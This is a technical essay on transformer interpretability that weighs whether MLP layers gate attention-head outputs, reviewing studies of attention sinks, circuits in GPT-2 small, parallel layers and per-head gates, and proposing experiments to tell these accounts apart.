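The same deletion would be informative in GPT-2 small. According to the regression, L9H8's output leaves layer 9 at 1.08 times its original strength, and Lv and colleagues think that a later MLP turns "France" into "Paris". Deleting the head's original output just after the layer-9 MLP would leave 0.08 times that strength, so "Paris" should lose much of its advantage over other capitals. If "Paris" kept its advantage, the layer-9 MLP would probably have rewritten the information already. L10H0 should stay fixed because it can fetch the country's name again.

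### Telling a head from a token

None of these experiments changed a single head's output only in the input to the MLP that directly follows it. Testing the gating hypothesis requires such an experiment, which would also have to distinguish the MLP's response to the head from its response to the token.

Suppose the layer-9 MLP removes half of whatever score "France" has in the residual stream. Earlier layers have added 4 and L9H8 adds 2, so the MLP removes 3. Without L9H8 in its input, it removes 2. The difference of 1 is half of L9H8's contribution, but this doesn't show that the MLP erases half of the head's output. The MLP would treat any other source of "France" the same way, and it would leave alone the parts of L9H8's output that don't affect that token's score.

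Two controls would expose this. The first replaces L9H8's output in the MLP's input with a different vector that raises "France" equally. An MLP that erases a token responds equally to both vectors. The second removes only the part of L9H8's output along the unembedding vector of "France", then only the rest. The same MLP responds only to the removal of the part along "France".

The changed input also has to be realistic, so replacing L9H8's output with its output from "The capital of Japan is" would be better than removing it. The head still writes a country's name at about its usual strength, and the two outputs differ mostly in what is specific to the country.

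The table lists the expected results of the swap. "Along the swap" means the change in the MLP's output in the direction of the new head output minus the old one.

| What the MLP does | Change along the swap | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifies the head's output | Positive | Random vectors of the same length get a weaker or negative response |
| Erases the head's output | Negative | Random vectors get a weaker response |
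| Damps everything | Negative | Random vectors get about the same response |
| Lowers a country's name, whatever its source | Negative | Other vectors that raise the same name equally get the same response |
| Turns countries into capitals | Near zero if the two have unrelated directions | "Tokyo" gains on "Paris", even if the head's output is deleted after the MLP reads it |

A clear result in one of the first two rows would count as gating only if the same swap produced a different response in another context, such as a sentence about France's language.

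## Ruling out other ways of selecting among heads

Lv and colleagues identified the MLP as the part that selects among heads partly by elimination, after finding nothing useful in the lengths of the heads' outputs. This reasoning holds only if no other part of the transformer can select among the heads.

Suppose a later component reads the stream along a direction u of length 1. Leaving aside layer normalisation and anything the MLP writes in other directions, it receives from head h

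(1 + c_h) × ‖a_h‖ × cos(a_h, u)

The gating hypothesis is about the gain, 1 + c_h, but other factors can also change how much each head affects a later component. Attention can change the length of the head's output, ‖a_h‖, before the MLP runs. The cosine differs between later components because each reads its own directions. Each component also receives the total from all heads, so several weak contributions can outweigh a strong one.

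### Heads that silence themselves

A head's attention weights sum to one, so a head with nothing to contribute still has to attend to something. Many heads then attend to a sink, usually the first token, whose value vector is close to zero.

Suppose that, after the output matrix, the sink's vector has length 0.1 and the vector for "France" has length 10. With 95% of its attention on the sink and 5% on "France", the head writes 0.5 along the "France" direction and about 0.1 from the sink. If the attention score of "France" rises by 4.3 relative to the sink's, its share grows to about 80%, and the head writes 8 along the "France" direction, sixteen times as much as before. The MLP that follows does not cause this increase, although neurons in an earlier MLP can cause such a shift in attention.

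Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured how many heads are inactive in 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. They scored each head on six quantities:

- its average attention to the first token
- how concentrated its attention is
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of its output

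They also divided each score by the average for the head's layer, which made 12 scores in total. Then they tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, while setting low-scoring heads to zero. They chose these heads separately for each input. For each model, they looked for the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

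Scoring heads by their attention to the first token allowed an average of 4.6% of them to be removed. Using the best of the other scores for each model raised the average to 12.2%, with a range from 5.8% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 20.6% in one version of OLMo 2. The average length of a head's output, relative to its layer, was the best score in eight of the 14 models.

The comparison somewhat favours the new scores, because it compares one score with the best of eleven on the same exam. A removable head may also be redundant rather than silent. Still, the results show that attention to the first token is a poor sign of silence. In the base OLMo 2 model, it identified only 0.4% of heads as removable, compared with 8.3% for the best alternative. In GPT-2 small, for example, Lv and colleagues' last-layer heads attend mostly to the first token but write common words.

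Whether a head is dormant can also depend on the input, as gating would. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Llama-2-7B in which zeroing a head made no difference on Wikipedia text where the head was dormant, but could have a different effect on text from GitHub.

These shares are too small for silent heads alone to explain how the model selects among heads. The study didn't include GPT-2 small, but if 12% of its heads were silent on a given prompt, that would be only one or two of the twelve heads in a layer. Heads that write weakly without being silent may matter more, and a count based on a threshold misses them. The study also measured the lengths of head outputs before the output matrix was applied. That matrix can change a vector's length, so a test of gating should measure a_h itself.

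To compare self-silencing with gating, one could record both the length and the gain of a head's output on many prompts. On a logarithmic scale, the two add up:

log(net output) = log ‖a_h‖ + log(1 + c_h)

This works as long as the gain is positive. If the length varies sixteenfold and the gain varies only between 0.9 and 1.1, attention accounts for about 93% of the range. L9H8 probably resembles this case when the topic changes, since it is active on prompts about countries and inactive on prompts about products. That difference doesn't show whether its gain changes among country prompts.

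### Heads that win by size

Among the heads that do write something, those with long output vectors have the most influence on the sum. Katz and Belinkov (2023) studied this in *VISIT*, using GPT-2 medium and 100 factual prompts that the model answered correctly. They used the logit lens to find the 50 highest-ranked tokens for each head's output, then counted how many were also in the top 50 for the layer's whole attention output.

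Only the few heads with the largest outputs shared many tokens with the total. Katz and Belinkov concluded that attention works as a "selective association gate", which promotes some heads' meanings by making their outputs much larger than those of the other heads.

Some of this overlap follows from the geometry. GPT-2 medium has 16 heads per layer. If one head writes a vector of length 5, the other 15 write vectors of length 1, and all of them are perpendicular, then the sum has length √(25 + 15), or about 6.3, and its cosine is 0.79 with the long vector and 0.16 with each short one. The top tokens of the sum would therefore resemble those of the head with the longest output, even if that were the same head on every prompt.

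Size can act as a gate only if different heads have the longest outputs on different prompts, and a head's output grows when that head is useful. Katz and Belinkov report that the lengths vary from one generation to another, but they didn't test whether the longest heads were the useful ones, or intervene on the lengths to see whether the answer changed.

Katz and Belinkov's finding seems to contradict that of Lv and colleagues, who found nothing meaningful in the lengths of head outputs. Both can be right, because a head can dominate the attention output without helping the answer. Heads that write common words or suppress the right name may have outputs just as long as L9H8's. Lv and colleagues were looking for lengths that would reveal the useful heads, whereas Katz and Belinkov asked which heads' outputs the total attention output resembled.

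The prompts could also hide an effect of output size. All 225 prompts in the main experiment ask for a capital, so L9H8 should be active on all of them. Its output might be much longer on them than on ordinary text without being unusually long for its layer. Lv and colleagues report their null result in one sentence, without figures, so readers cannot check this.

The total length of a head's output can also be misleading. Suppose one head writes the same vector of length 10 on every prompt, and another writes a vector of length 3 whose direction depends on the country. The first head looks more important, but only the second can help the model choose between Paris and Tokyo. Subtracting each head's average output before measuring its length would reduce the first head's length to zero and rank the second above it.

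A direct test would rescale every head's output to its typical length on unrelated text, keeping its direction, and then rerun the rest of the model. If "Paris" lost its lead over other capitals, the lengths of the head outputs would account for some of the selection. An MLP gate could still contribute, but c_h would have to change between prompts even after the rescaling.

### Adding up weak evidence

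The right answer can also win when no head is silent or unusually large. Suppose four heads write at the end of "The capital of France is". Each adds 1 to the logit of "Paris" and 1 to the logits of two other tokens:

| Head | Adds to "Paris" | Also adds 1 to |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attending to "France" | 1 | French, Lyon |
| Head 2, attending to "France" | 1 | wine, euro |
| Head 3, attending to "capital" | 1 | London, Tokyo |
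| Head 4, attending to "capital" | 1 | Rome, Berlin |
| Sum | 4 | 1 for each of the eight tokens |

No head raises "Paris" more than its other two tokens, but the sum puts "Paris" ahead by 3. The softmax magnifies this lead. If the contributions were 4 instead of 1 and the rest of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens stayed at zero, one head alone would give "Paris" a probability of 0.1%, while all four together would give it 99.4%. Every head has a coefficient of 1 in the sum, and the effect doesn't require the MLP.

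*Summing Up the Facts* gives another example, in which a model has to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and "false" always scores 1.5. "True" therefore scores higher than "false" only for multiples of 6. Adding the contributions and then comparing the scores requires both conditions to hold, although neither circuit affects the other.

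The paper looked for this kind of addition in Pythia-2.8B, using prompts that name a subject and ask for one fact about it. It measured how much each head directly raised the score of the right answer, and divided that effect among the tokens the head attended to. It classified a head as a subject head if the subject's tokens contributed more than ten times as much as the relation's tokens. Relation heads had the opposite ratio, and mixed heads drew on both sets of tokens.

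Relation heads raise many answers of the right kind, such as many capitals, largely regardless of the subject. When the researchers patched the leading relation heads, performance didn't fall on average, which fits the idea that these heads don't depend on the subject. Subject heads write facts about the subject regardless of the question. For example, head 17 in layer 22 writes "basketball" for basketball players, and the model still extracts "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from.

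Such misfires are some evidence against a precise gate. If the MLPs erased the output of every irrelevant head, facts the prompt didn't ask for should rarely reach the model's output, but the paper finds them among the top tokens. This doesn't rule out partial erasure, because "basketball" might have ranked higher without it. The prompts are also a small handwritten set, and the paper counted an answer as correct if it was among the top ten tokens.

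Addition alone can also favour the wrong answer. If head 1 added 5 to "French" instead of 1, "French" would beat "Paris" by 5 to 4, and the model would need some way to reduce head 1's contribution to answer correctly. The most useful prompts for testing the gating hypothesis are therefore those where simply adding the heads' outputs to the incoming stream favours a wrong answer, but the full model gets it right. If undoing the MLP's response to the misleading head brought back the wrong answer, addition could not be the whole explanation.

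Addition does not explain at least one case. In Niwa and colleagues' study of dates, the signal from attention barely changed the answer unless the MLPs could respond to it.

### Heads that redirect other heads

An earlier head can also determine what a later head writes. The best-known case is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

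At the second "John", some heads attend to earlier tokens and signal that the name is a repeat. At the end of the sentence, four inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) read this signal and write it to the residual stream there. The signal changes the queries of three "name mover" heads (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0), so they attend less to "John" and mostly to "Mary", which they copy to the output.

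Wang and colleagues tested the signal by replacing the inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Normally, the signal marks the first "John" as the position to avoid, and the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by 3.55 on average. When the replacement outputs marked the position of "Mary" instead, the difference fell to −0.99. When they also carried the name "Mary" in place of "John", it fell to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

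This selection is strong, and it happens before the name movers write anything. An MLP gate would instead change how much of the name movers' output remained without changing their attention patterns. Those patterns are enough to distinguish the two mechanisms, and here they changed as predicted.

The circuit also has two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, that act after the name has reached the stream. They attend to names and write vectors that lower those names' scores. Both also work against the right answer in the capitals task. They seem to depend on the name movers, because when Wang and colleagues removed all three, the two heads lowered the right answer's score less, and L10H7 began to raise it. This resembles the erasure by heads in the four-layer model.

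MLPs still matter in this task. Wang and colleagues replaced each MLP's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names. Replacing the first MLP reversed the model's preference, but replacing any one of the others had little effect. Replacing all eleven MLPs after the first lowered the difference between the names to −1.1, so the model could no longer do the task.

The results for single MLPs count against strong gating by the MLP in layer 9, which directly follows two of the name movers. If the model needed this MLP to amplify those heads in order to predict "Mary", fixing the MLP at its average output should make that prediction much worse. Backup heads and later MLPs might compensate, though, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

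The joint result is harder to interpret because replacing eleven MLPs disturbs the input to every later head, and the MLPs could be supplying the inhibition heads with information instead of gating any head's output. The circuit recovers 87% of the model's preference for the right name, but this doesn't show that heads can do the task alone, because Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs in place when they tested the circuit.

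Their path patching also lets the MLPs' outputs change, so L7H9, for example, could affect L9H9 partly through the MLPs in layers 7 and 8. Repeating the experiment with those two MLPs' outputs frozen would show how much of the suppression passes directly from head to head.

### Later components that read only some directions

Even if the inhibition signal travels directly, L9H9 still has to separate it from everything else in the residual stream. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found in *Talking Heads* that the head can do this by reading only a few directions.

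They used singular value decomposition to split the matrix that maps a head's input to its output into 64 components that add up to the original matrix. Each component reads one direction and writes one direction. They then measured how strongly each component's output feeds into the matrix that sets another head's attention. For whole heads, this measure was too noisy to be useful and didn't reliably give higher scores to pairs known to interact. For single components, the links stood out, with one component of L8H6 linked to L9H9 five standard deviations more strongly than the head's average component.

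To test these links, Merullo and colleagues deleted one component at a time and measured how much more L9H9 attended to the right name than to the first mention of the wrong one. Deleting the most strongly linked component reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, except in L7H3, where it had little effect. These reductions are notable because each test removed only one of the 64 components in one of the four inhibition heads.

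They also replaced a head's whole output with a multiple of one component's output direction. Depending on its sign, the multiple steered L9H9 away from either the first or the second name in the sentence, so the component carries a name's position rather than the name itself. When they swapped only these signals between closely matched sentences, the difference between the two names' logits fell by 97.5% on average, and the model named the other person 35% of the time.

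Such narrow reading can solve much of the equal-weight problem, because a later component can pick out one head's output without the others being erased. Suppose each of the twelve heads in a GPT-2 small layer writes a vector of length 5, and one of them writes exactly along the direction that the later component reads. The component receives 5 from that head. If the other eleven write in unrelated directions, each contributes about ±0.18 (5/√768), and together they contribute roughly ±0.6. Even if all 143 other heads in the model wrote at that position, their combined interference would typically be about 2.2, less than half the signal.

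Reading has limits, however. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, then the same list without one of them, and tested whether it could name the missing one. Three components of the inhibition heads span a three-dimensional space in which different regions correspond to different objects. With around ten objects, the regions become small and fragmented. When the researchers moved the components into a region suited to the right answer, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects, and to about 51% with eight. This shows that the space affects the model's choice, but that the model doesn't use it very well by itself.

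They found narrow channels to the queries and values of later heads, but not in the one case they examined where a head affects another head's keys. They also started from a circuit that other researchers had already mapped, so narrow reading could be less common between heads that no one has studied.

If an MLP gates a head by doubling its output, every later component that reads this output receives twice as much of it. With selective reading, by contrast, one component can use the head's output while another ignores it. A test could undo the MLP's response along a head's output and check several later components. If they still used the same heads' outputs, the MLP's gain would not be selecting among them.

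### Several messages in one head

If later components read single directions, a whole head may be the wrong unit for measuring amplification and erasure. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied the same kind of decomposition to all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. They then trained a number between 0 and 1 for each direction to keep as few directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions.

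On Wang and colleagues' name sentences, keeping about 9% of the directions gave an exact-match score of 0.77, while accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70. Keeping about 3% gave an exact-match score of 0.86 on a task about the pronouns "he" and "she", but keeping about 5% gave only 0.33 on a task where the answer must be a greater number. Ahmad and colleagues describe the effect of this pruning as minimal, which seems to understate it for the last task.

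In most of the matrices, a direction with a value of 0 still contributed what it had written when the model ran on an altered version of the prompt. So the 9% includes only the directions that must carry information specific to the sentence. The rest may still supply grammar or other information that the two versions share.

In one name mover, L9H6, Ahmad and colleagues identified three directions that seem to have different functions. One responds 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token than to later ones. Another gives positive values to names (3.5 on average) and negative values to words for actions (−4.4). A third also responds to names, but more strongly to the first mention of "Kevin" (5.2) than to the second (2.1).

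The last two directions are perpendicular, but both respond to names, so it is not obvious that they have separate functions. The labels are based on how tokens activate the directions, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established what each direction causes. The finding that one head can carry several signals is better supported than any particular label.

This matters for the response coefficient. Suppose a head writes 3 along a direction that identifies a name and 4 along a perpendicular direction that gives its position. The MLP doubles the name and removes the position, so its response is (3, −4). The head's coefficient is

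c_h = (3 × 3 − 4 × 4) / (3² + 4²) = −0.28

That is close to the average damping of a random direction in GPT-2 small, so it would look like no selection, even though the MLP has amplified one message and erased the other.

To detect this, one could split the head's output into parts p_1, p_2 and so on, one for each direction its components write, and compute a coefficient for each part:

c_h,i = ( [m(r) − m(r − p_i)] · p_i ) / ‖p_i‖²

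With up to 64 parts per head, some coefficients would look striking by chance, so a study should pick the interesting parts using one set of prompts and test them on another. It should also compare them with random directions, because Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that MLPs in gated models amplify some directions and damp others anyway.

A head can also be too small a unit for describing what an MLP amplifies. L9H6 and L9H9 both copy names, so an MLP that doubled the direction for "Mary" would amplify part of each head's output.

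### Comparing the accounts on two wordings

Lv and colleagues' prompts are good for comparing these accounts, because the country's name stands out much less in "France's capital is" than in "the capital of France is", even though L9H8 is important in both.

Comparing the probability of "France" under the two wordings isn't enough, because the second wording also makes "located" more likely. A higher logit for "located" can lower the probability of "France" even if the outputs of L9H8 and the MLP don't change. The comparison should therefore use the logit of "France" relative to those of other countries, along with the following measurements.

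| Account | What should differ with "France's capital is" |
|---|---|
| L9H8 silences itself | It attends more to the first token and writes a shorter vector |
| Size | L9H8's vector is shorter relative to those of other heads in its layer |
| Addition | L9H8 contributes about as much, but fewer other components raise "France" |
| Suppression by heads | L9H8 attends less to "France", and restoring the outputs of certain earlier heads reverses this |
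| Selective reading | The logit lens picks up less of "France", but the directions that later components read carry about as much of it |
| Gating by the layer-9 MLP | L9H8 writes about the same vector, but its response coefficient is lower |

Several rows could be true at once. Self-silencing and suppression by heads would look the same in L9H8's output, and we could only tell them apart by intervening on the earlier heads. But if L9H8 wrote the same vector with both wordings and its coefficient also stayed the same, the layer-9 MLP gating L9H8 could not explain why "France" stands out less.

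## Comparing architectures and adding explicit gates

In some transformers, the MLP cannot gate the heads in its own layer because it never receives their outputs. If these models predict text as well as standard ones, a transformer doesn't need that kind of gating to perform well. Researchers have also given each head a gate that scales its output before the layer adds it to the others. If MLPs already select well among heads, these gates should improve performance only slightly.

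### Layers that run attention and the MLP in parallel

A parallel layer differs from a standard one only in that its MLP reads the stream from before attention (r_pre) instead of after it (r_mid):

r_post = r_pre + a_1 + … + a_H + MLP(r_pre)

In a parallel layer, removing a head's output leaves the MLP's input unchanged, so c_h is exactly 0 for every head in the layer.

Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki introduced this design in 2021 with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Its main advantage is speed, because processors that share a layer's work combine their partial results once per layer instead of twice. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that the change raised training throughput by 15% in GPT-J's codebase. For Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) found that a version with standard layers took 14% longer per step.

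Claims about quality are less precise. *GPT-NeoX-20B* describes the two designs' loss curves as comparable early in training, and *Pythia* (2023) states that the parallel design does not harm quality. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) found no measurable loss of quality and describes this as consistent with the PaLM team's 2022 report.

*First Attentions Last* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on web text that differ in what their MLPs receive. The table shows each model's perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next tokens, so lower is better.

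| Design | What each MLP reads | 774M parameters | 1.5B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The stream, including its own layer's heads | 17.75 | 14.72 |
| Parallel | The stream without its own layer's heads | 17.80 | – |
| FAL | As in parallel, plus the first layer's attention output | 17.55 | 14.23 |
| FAL+ | As in standard, plus the first layer's attention output | 17.24 | 14.12 |
| First connection only | As in parallel, except in the first layer | 17.98 | – |

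The parallel model gives the correct token about 0.3% less probability than the standard one, which is probably too small a difference to mean anything. Kim and colleagues trained each model only once, for lack of computing power, and the last row suggests how much such results can vary. That model keeps one more connection than the parallel model, yet its perplexity is 0.18 higher. (Its first layer also applies normalisation slightly differently, which may contribute.)

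FAL beats the standard model even though its later MLPs don't receive output from their own layer's attention heads. But that connection still seems to help, because FAL+ keeps it and gives the correct token more probability than FAL does, by 1.8% at the smaller size and 0.8% at the larger one.

Results on one benchmark, ReCoRD, hint at a link with selection. A model must fill a gap in a sentence with a name from a passage, so one that could favour the right head's output should do well. At 774 million parameters, the two models with the connection scored 57.4 and 56.2, while the parallel model scored 48.6 and FAL 52.6. The pattern didn't hold at 1.5 billion, where FAL scored 78.7, between the standard model (78.4) and FAL+ (79.0).

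These comparisons make it unlikely that good performance requires gating by the MLP in the same layer. They don't rule out gating by later MLPs, since the heads' outputs remain in the residual stream. For example, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the MLPs in Pythia-160M, which has parallel layers, still damp what the previous layer has written. A standard model may also use the connection from attention to the MLP in the same layer for gating, even if a parallel model manages without one.

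Parallel models could also provide a control for the regression by Lv and colleagues. Pythia-160M has the same number of layers, heads and stream dimensions as GPT-2 small, but its MLPs receive no input from the heads in the same layer. If someone fitted its MLP outputs to those heads, any nonzero coefficients would have to come from shared causes or chance. If the coefficients resembled GPT-2 small's, with a mixture of apparent amplification and erasure, the regression would be poor evidence of gating in either model.

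### Cutting the connection after training

Kim and colleagues also removed the connection from models that had been trained with it. The heads still wrote to the stream, but each MLP read the stream as it was before its own layer's attention. For comparison, the researchers removed attention altogether.

| Model | Original perplexity | Connection removed | Attention removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.39 | 892 | 5,340 |
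| CodeLLaMA-34B | 1.80 | 37.1 | 1,485 |
| LLaMA3.2-11B-Vision | 25.1 | 505 | 3,996 |

They emphasise that removing the connection does less damage than removing attention. The damage is still severe. On a logarithmic scale, it is 73% as large as the damage from removing attention in LLaMA2-7B, 45% as large in CodeLLaMA-34B and 59% as large in the vision model.

So a model can learn to work without the connection, but a model trained with it depends on it heavily. This dependence could come from gating, from MLPs turning head outputs into new features, or from the disruption of cutting the connection in every layer at once, since small errors in early layers would change the inputs to all the later ones.

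The result also counts against one of the paper's arguments for removing the connection. Kim and colleagues found that MLP inputs in neighbouring layers of LLaMA2-7B were very similar (0.98 out of a maximum of 1), and inferred that an MLP may not need the latest attention output. But perplexity rose from 7.39 to 892 when the connection was removed. Two inputs that are nearly the same overall can still differ in the small part that identifies France.

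A milder intervention did much less damage. In *CQIL*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave one layer of LLaMA-7B the same input as the layer before it, without the previous layer's output. The layer's MLP still received the output of its own attention heads. For most middle layers, perplexity stayed close to the original value of about 6. The model therefore probably doesn't rely on any single middle layer to correct the previous one, although other layers may compensate.

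One could test what an MLP does with the outputs of its own layer's heads by cutting the connection from the heads to the MLP in a single layer, then adding back only the part of the MLP's normal response that lies along those outputs. The MLP would mainly be scaling the heads' outputs if this restored most of the lost performance, and mainly writing something new if it restored little.

### Giving every head its own gate

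Researchers had tried weighting heads before large language models used gates. *Semantic Representation and Inference for NLP* (Wang, 2020) introduced several new designs, including attention with weighted gates. Mixture-of-Head attention, a 2024 design, replaces the plain sum of heads with a weighted sum.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 variants at a larger scale. Most had 15 billion parameters, with about 2.5 billion active for each token, and trained on 400 billion tokens. Some had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens.

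The simplest of their successful gates multiplies each head's output by one number:

a_h = σ(w_h · x) × W_h z_h

Here z_h is the head's weighted average of value vectors, W_h is its output matrix, x is the normalised stream entering the layer, and w_h is a learned vector. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If w_h · x is −2, the gate keeps 12% of the head's output, and if it is 2, the gate keeps 88%. Another version has a separate gate for every entry of z_h, so it can also change the direction of the head's output.

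These gates act before the layer adds the heads' outputs together, so unlike an MLP, which receives only the sum, they can scale one head without changing the others. However, they read the residual stream before attention runs, so they can respond to a prompt that calls for a country but not to the country a head then retrieves.

The table compares several versions of the 15-billion-parameter model.

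| Change to attention | Perplexity | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% |
| 16 more heads per layer | 5.953 | – |
| One gate per head | 5.792 | 7.3% |
| One gate per entry, separate for each head | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| One gate per entry, shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| Gates that don't depend on the input | 5.917 | 36.4% |
| Gates limited to values between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | 45.1% |
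| Normalised head outputs, no gates | 5.847 | – |

The best version gives the correct token about 4.6% more probability than the unmodified model. It also raises accuracy on the MMLU exam from 58.8% to 60.8%, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 52.9% to 55.3%. One gate per head achieves most of the improvement in perplexity with only 1.6 million extra parameters, while the version with more heads adds 201 million and improves perplexity much less. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, separate gates raised the probability of the correct token by only 0.8%, although Qiu and colleagues had narrowed that model's MLPs to keep the parameter count the same.

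The fall in attention to the first token suggests that heads with gates no longer need attention sinks to shrink their outputs. Qiu and colleagues released code and gated models, so others could check whether the gates also take over functions from the MLPs.

### Why better performance is weak evidence

Adding explicit gates improves standard models, but most of the improvement may have little to do with choosing between heads. It therefore may not show that the MLPs in standard models fail to gate heads well.

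The version with gates shared across heads multiplies every head's output by the same set of numbers, yet it achieves 85% of the best version's reduction in perplexity. This is an imperfect control, because different heads could learn to use different entries of their outputs, and shared gates could then weight some heads more than others. Still, separate gates matter much more for removing attention sinks than for lowering perplexity.

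Gates that don't depend on the input account for 41% of the best version's gain. They are fixed multipliers that the output matrix could absorb, so they can't make the model more expressive. This conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that they help by adding nonlinearity, which would let the layer compute something that matrix multiplication alone can't. The gates must have made training easier, unless the difference is due to chance.

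Normalising each head's output achieves 68% of the gain without any gates. It also makes it harder to select heads by the size of their output, since z_h then has roughly the same length whether or not it is useful, although the output matrix can still shrink some directions. If gates helped mainly by turning down unhelpful heads, normalisation should have helped less.

Experiments also provide direct evidence that gates make training easier. In a 48-layer model trained on a trillion tokens, raising the learning rate made the standard version diverge but lowered the gated version's perplexity. Gates also reduced the largest activation in each layer, averaged across layers, from 1,053 to 94. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations reduce rounding errors during training.

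An earlier design, SwitchHead, gives a similar reason for caution. It uses gates to select among experts, which are alternative versions of parts of a head. When Qiu and colleagues reduced it to one expert, the gates had nothing to select among, but much of the improvement remained.

Even the part of the gain that does come from selection would be compatible with gating by MLPs. If an MLP removed 60% of a misleading head's output, a gate that removed the rest would still help. The gate and the MLP could also select on different grounds. The gate might reduce a head's output because the prompt doesn't require that head, while the MLP might weaken an output because of its content. Improved performance is therefore better evidence that standard models select imperfectly than it is evidence about which component does the selecting.

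### Fitting gates to a finished model

Gates added after training avoid the problem of easier training, because the model's weights stay fixed. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 and adjusted these numbers to make the right answers to a task more likely. They tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on syntax, common sense and mathematics tasks.

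A gate near 1 might mean that the head is useful or that it makes no difference. To tell these apart, they fitted the gates twice, once with a slight push towards 1, which gives G⁺, and once with a slight push towards 0, which gives G⁻. This produces three types of head:

| Type | G⁺ | G⁻ | Effect of removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | Worse performance |
| Interfering | Low | Low | Better performance |
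| Irrelevant | High | Low | Little change |

They repeated the procedure with 10 random seeds for each model and task. About 63% of heads were irrelevant for syntax, 65% for common sense and 39% for mathematics. Facilitating heads made up 26%, 27% and 53%, respectively.

Interfering heads, which make the right answer less likely, are the most relevant to gating. If removing such a head helps, the rest of the model, including the MLPs, had not fully cancelled its effect, though an MLP may have erased most of it. A head would look irrelevant if an MLP erased its whole contribution, but also if it was inactive or another head did the same job. The large share of irrelevant heads therefore isn't evidence of erasure.

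Very few heads interfere consistently. Depending on the model and task, between 0% and 1.3% of heads were interfering in all 10 seeds, but between 13.8% and 59.2% were interfering in at least one. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Suppose one head adds 3 to a wrong answer's score and another subtracts 3. Together they do no harm, but if the gates turn off the second head, the first becomes harmful.

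This also complicates their check that removing interfering heads improves performance. They set these heads' gates to 0 or 1 while keeping the other heads at their G⁺ values, which already scaled down some of those heads. The improvement might differ in the normal model, where the MLPs receive every head's output at full strength.

The gates also stay the same for every prompt in a task and never exceed 1, so they can't show whether head selection changes from prompt to prompt or which heads would be more useful if amplified.

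A second experiment suggests a better test of whether MLPs respond to context. Nam and colleagues gave a Llama model the same simple tasks, such as turning singular nouns into plurals, either through examples or through a written instruction. They then fitted gates to preserve the model's ability to do the tasks from one kind of prompt and destroy its ability to do them from the other, leaving out one task to see whether the effect carried over. When they left out the plurals task, gates fitted to preserve learning from examples lowered accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions.

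Some heads therefore matter for one kind of prompt and much less for the other. If the MLPs gate these heads, the response coefficients should be higher on the prompts where the heads are needed, even after matching how strongly the heads write. If the coefficients stay the same, selection probably happens elsewhere.

### Combining the two changes

A stronger architectural test would be to train four types of model on the same data, with standard or parallel layers and with or without head gates, using several random seeds for each. Researchers could then compare how much the gates help in standard layers and in parallel layers.

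If MLPs in standard layers already gate the heads in their own layer, explicit gates should help more in parallel layers, where MLPs can't gate those heads. For instance, gates might lower the loss by 0.03 in standard models and 0.05 in parallel ones. Gates may also make training easier, so each design should have a version whose gates don't depend on the input, and that version's gain should be subtracted from the gain with input-dependent gates. A similar gain in both designs would be harder to interpret, because MLPs in later layers of the parallel model could gate the heads instead.

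Measuring the response coefficients in all four models would help resolve this. Attention sinks nearly disappear when heads have gates, which suggests that the gates took over the sinks' function. If MLPs perform the same function, their coefficients for a given head should vary less between contexts once that head has a gate. In the parallel models, the coefficients would have to come from the next layer's MLP, because same-layer coefficients are zero by design.
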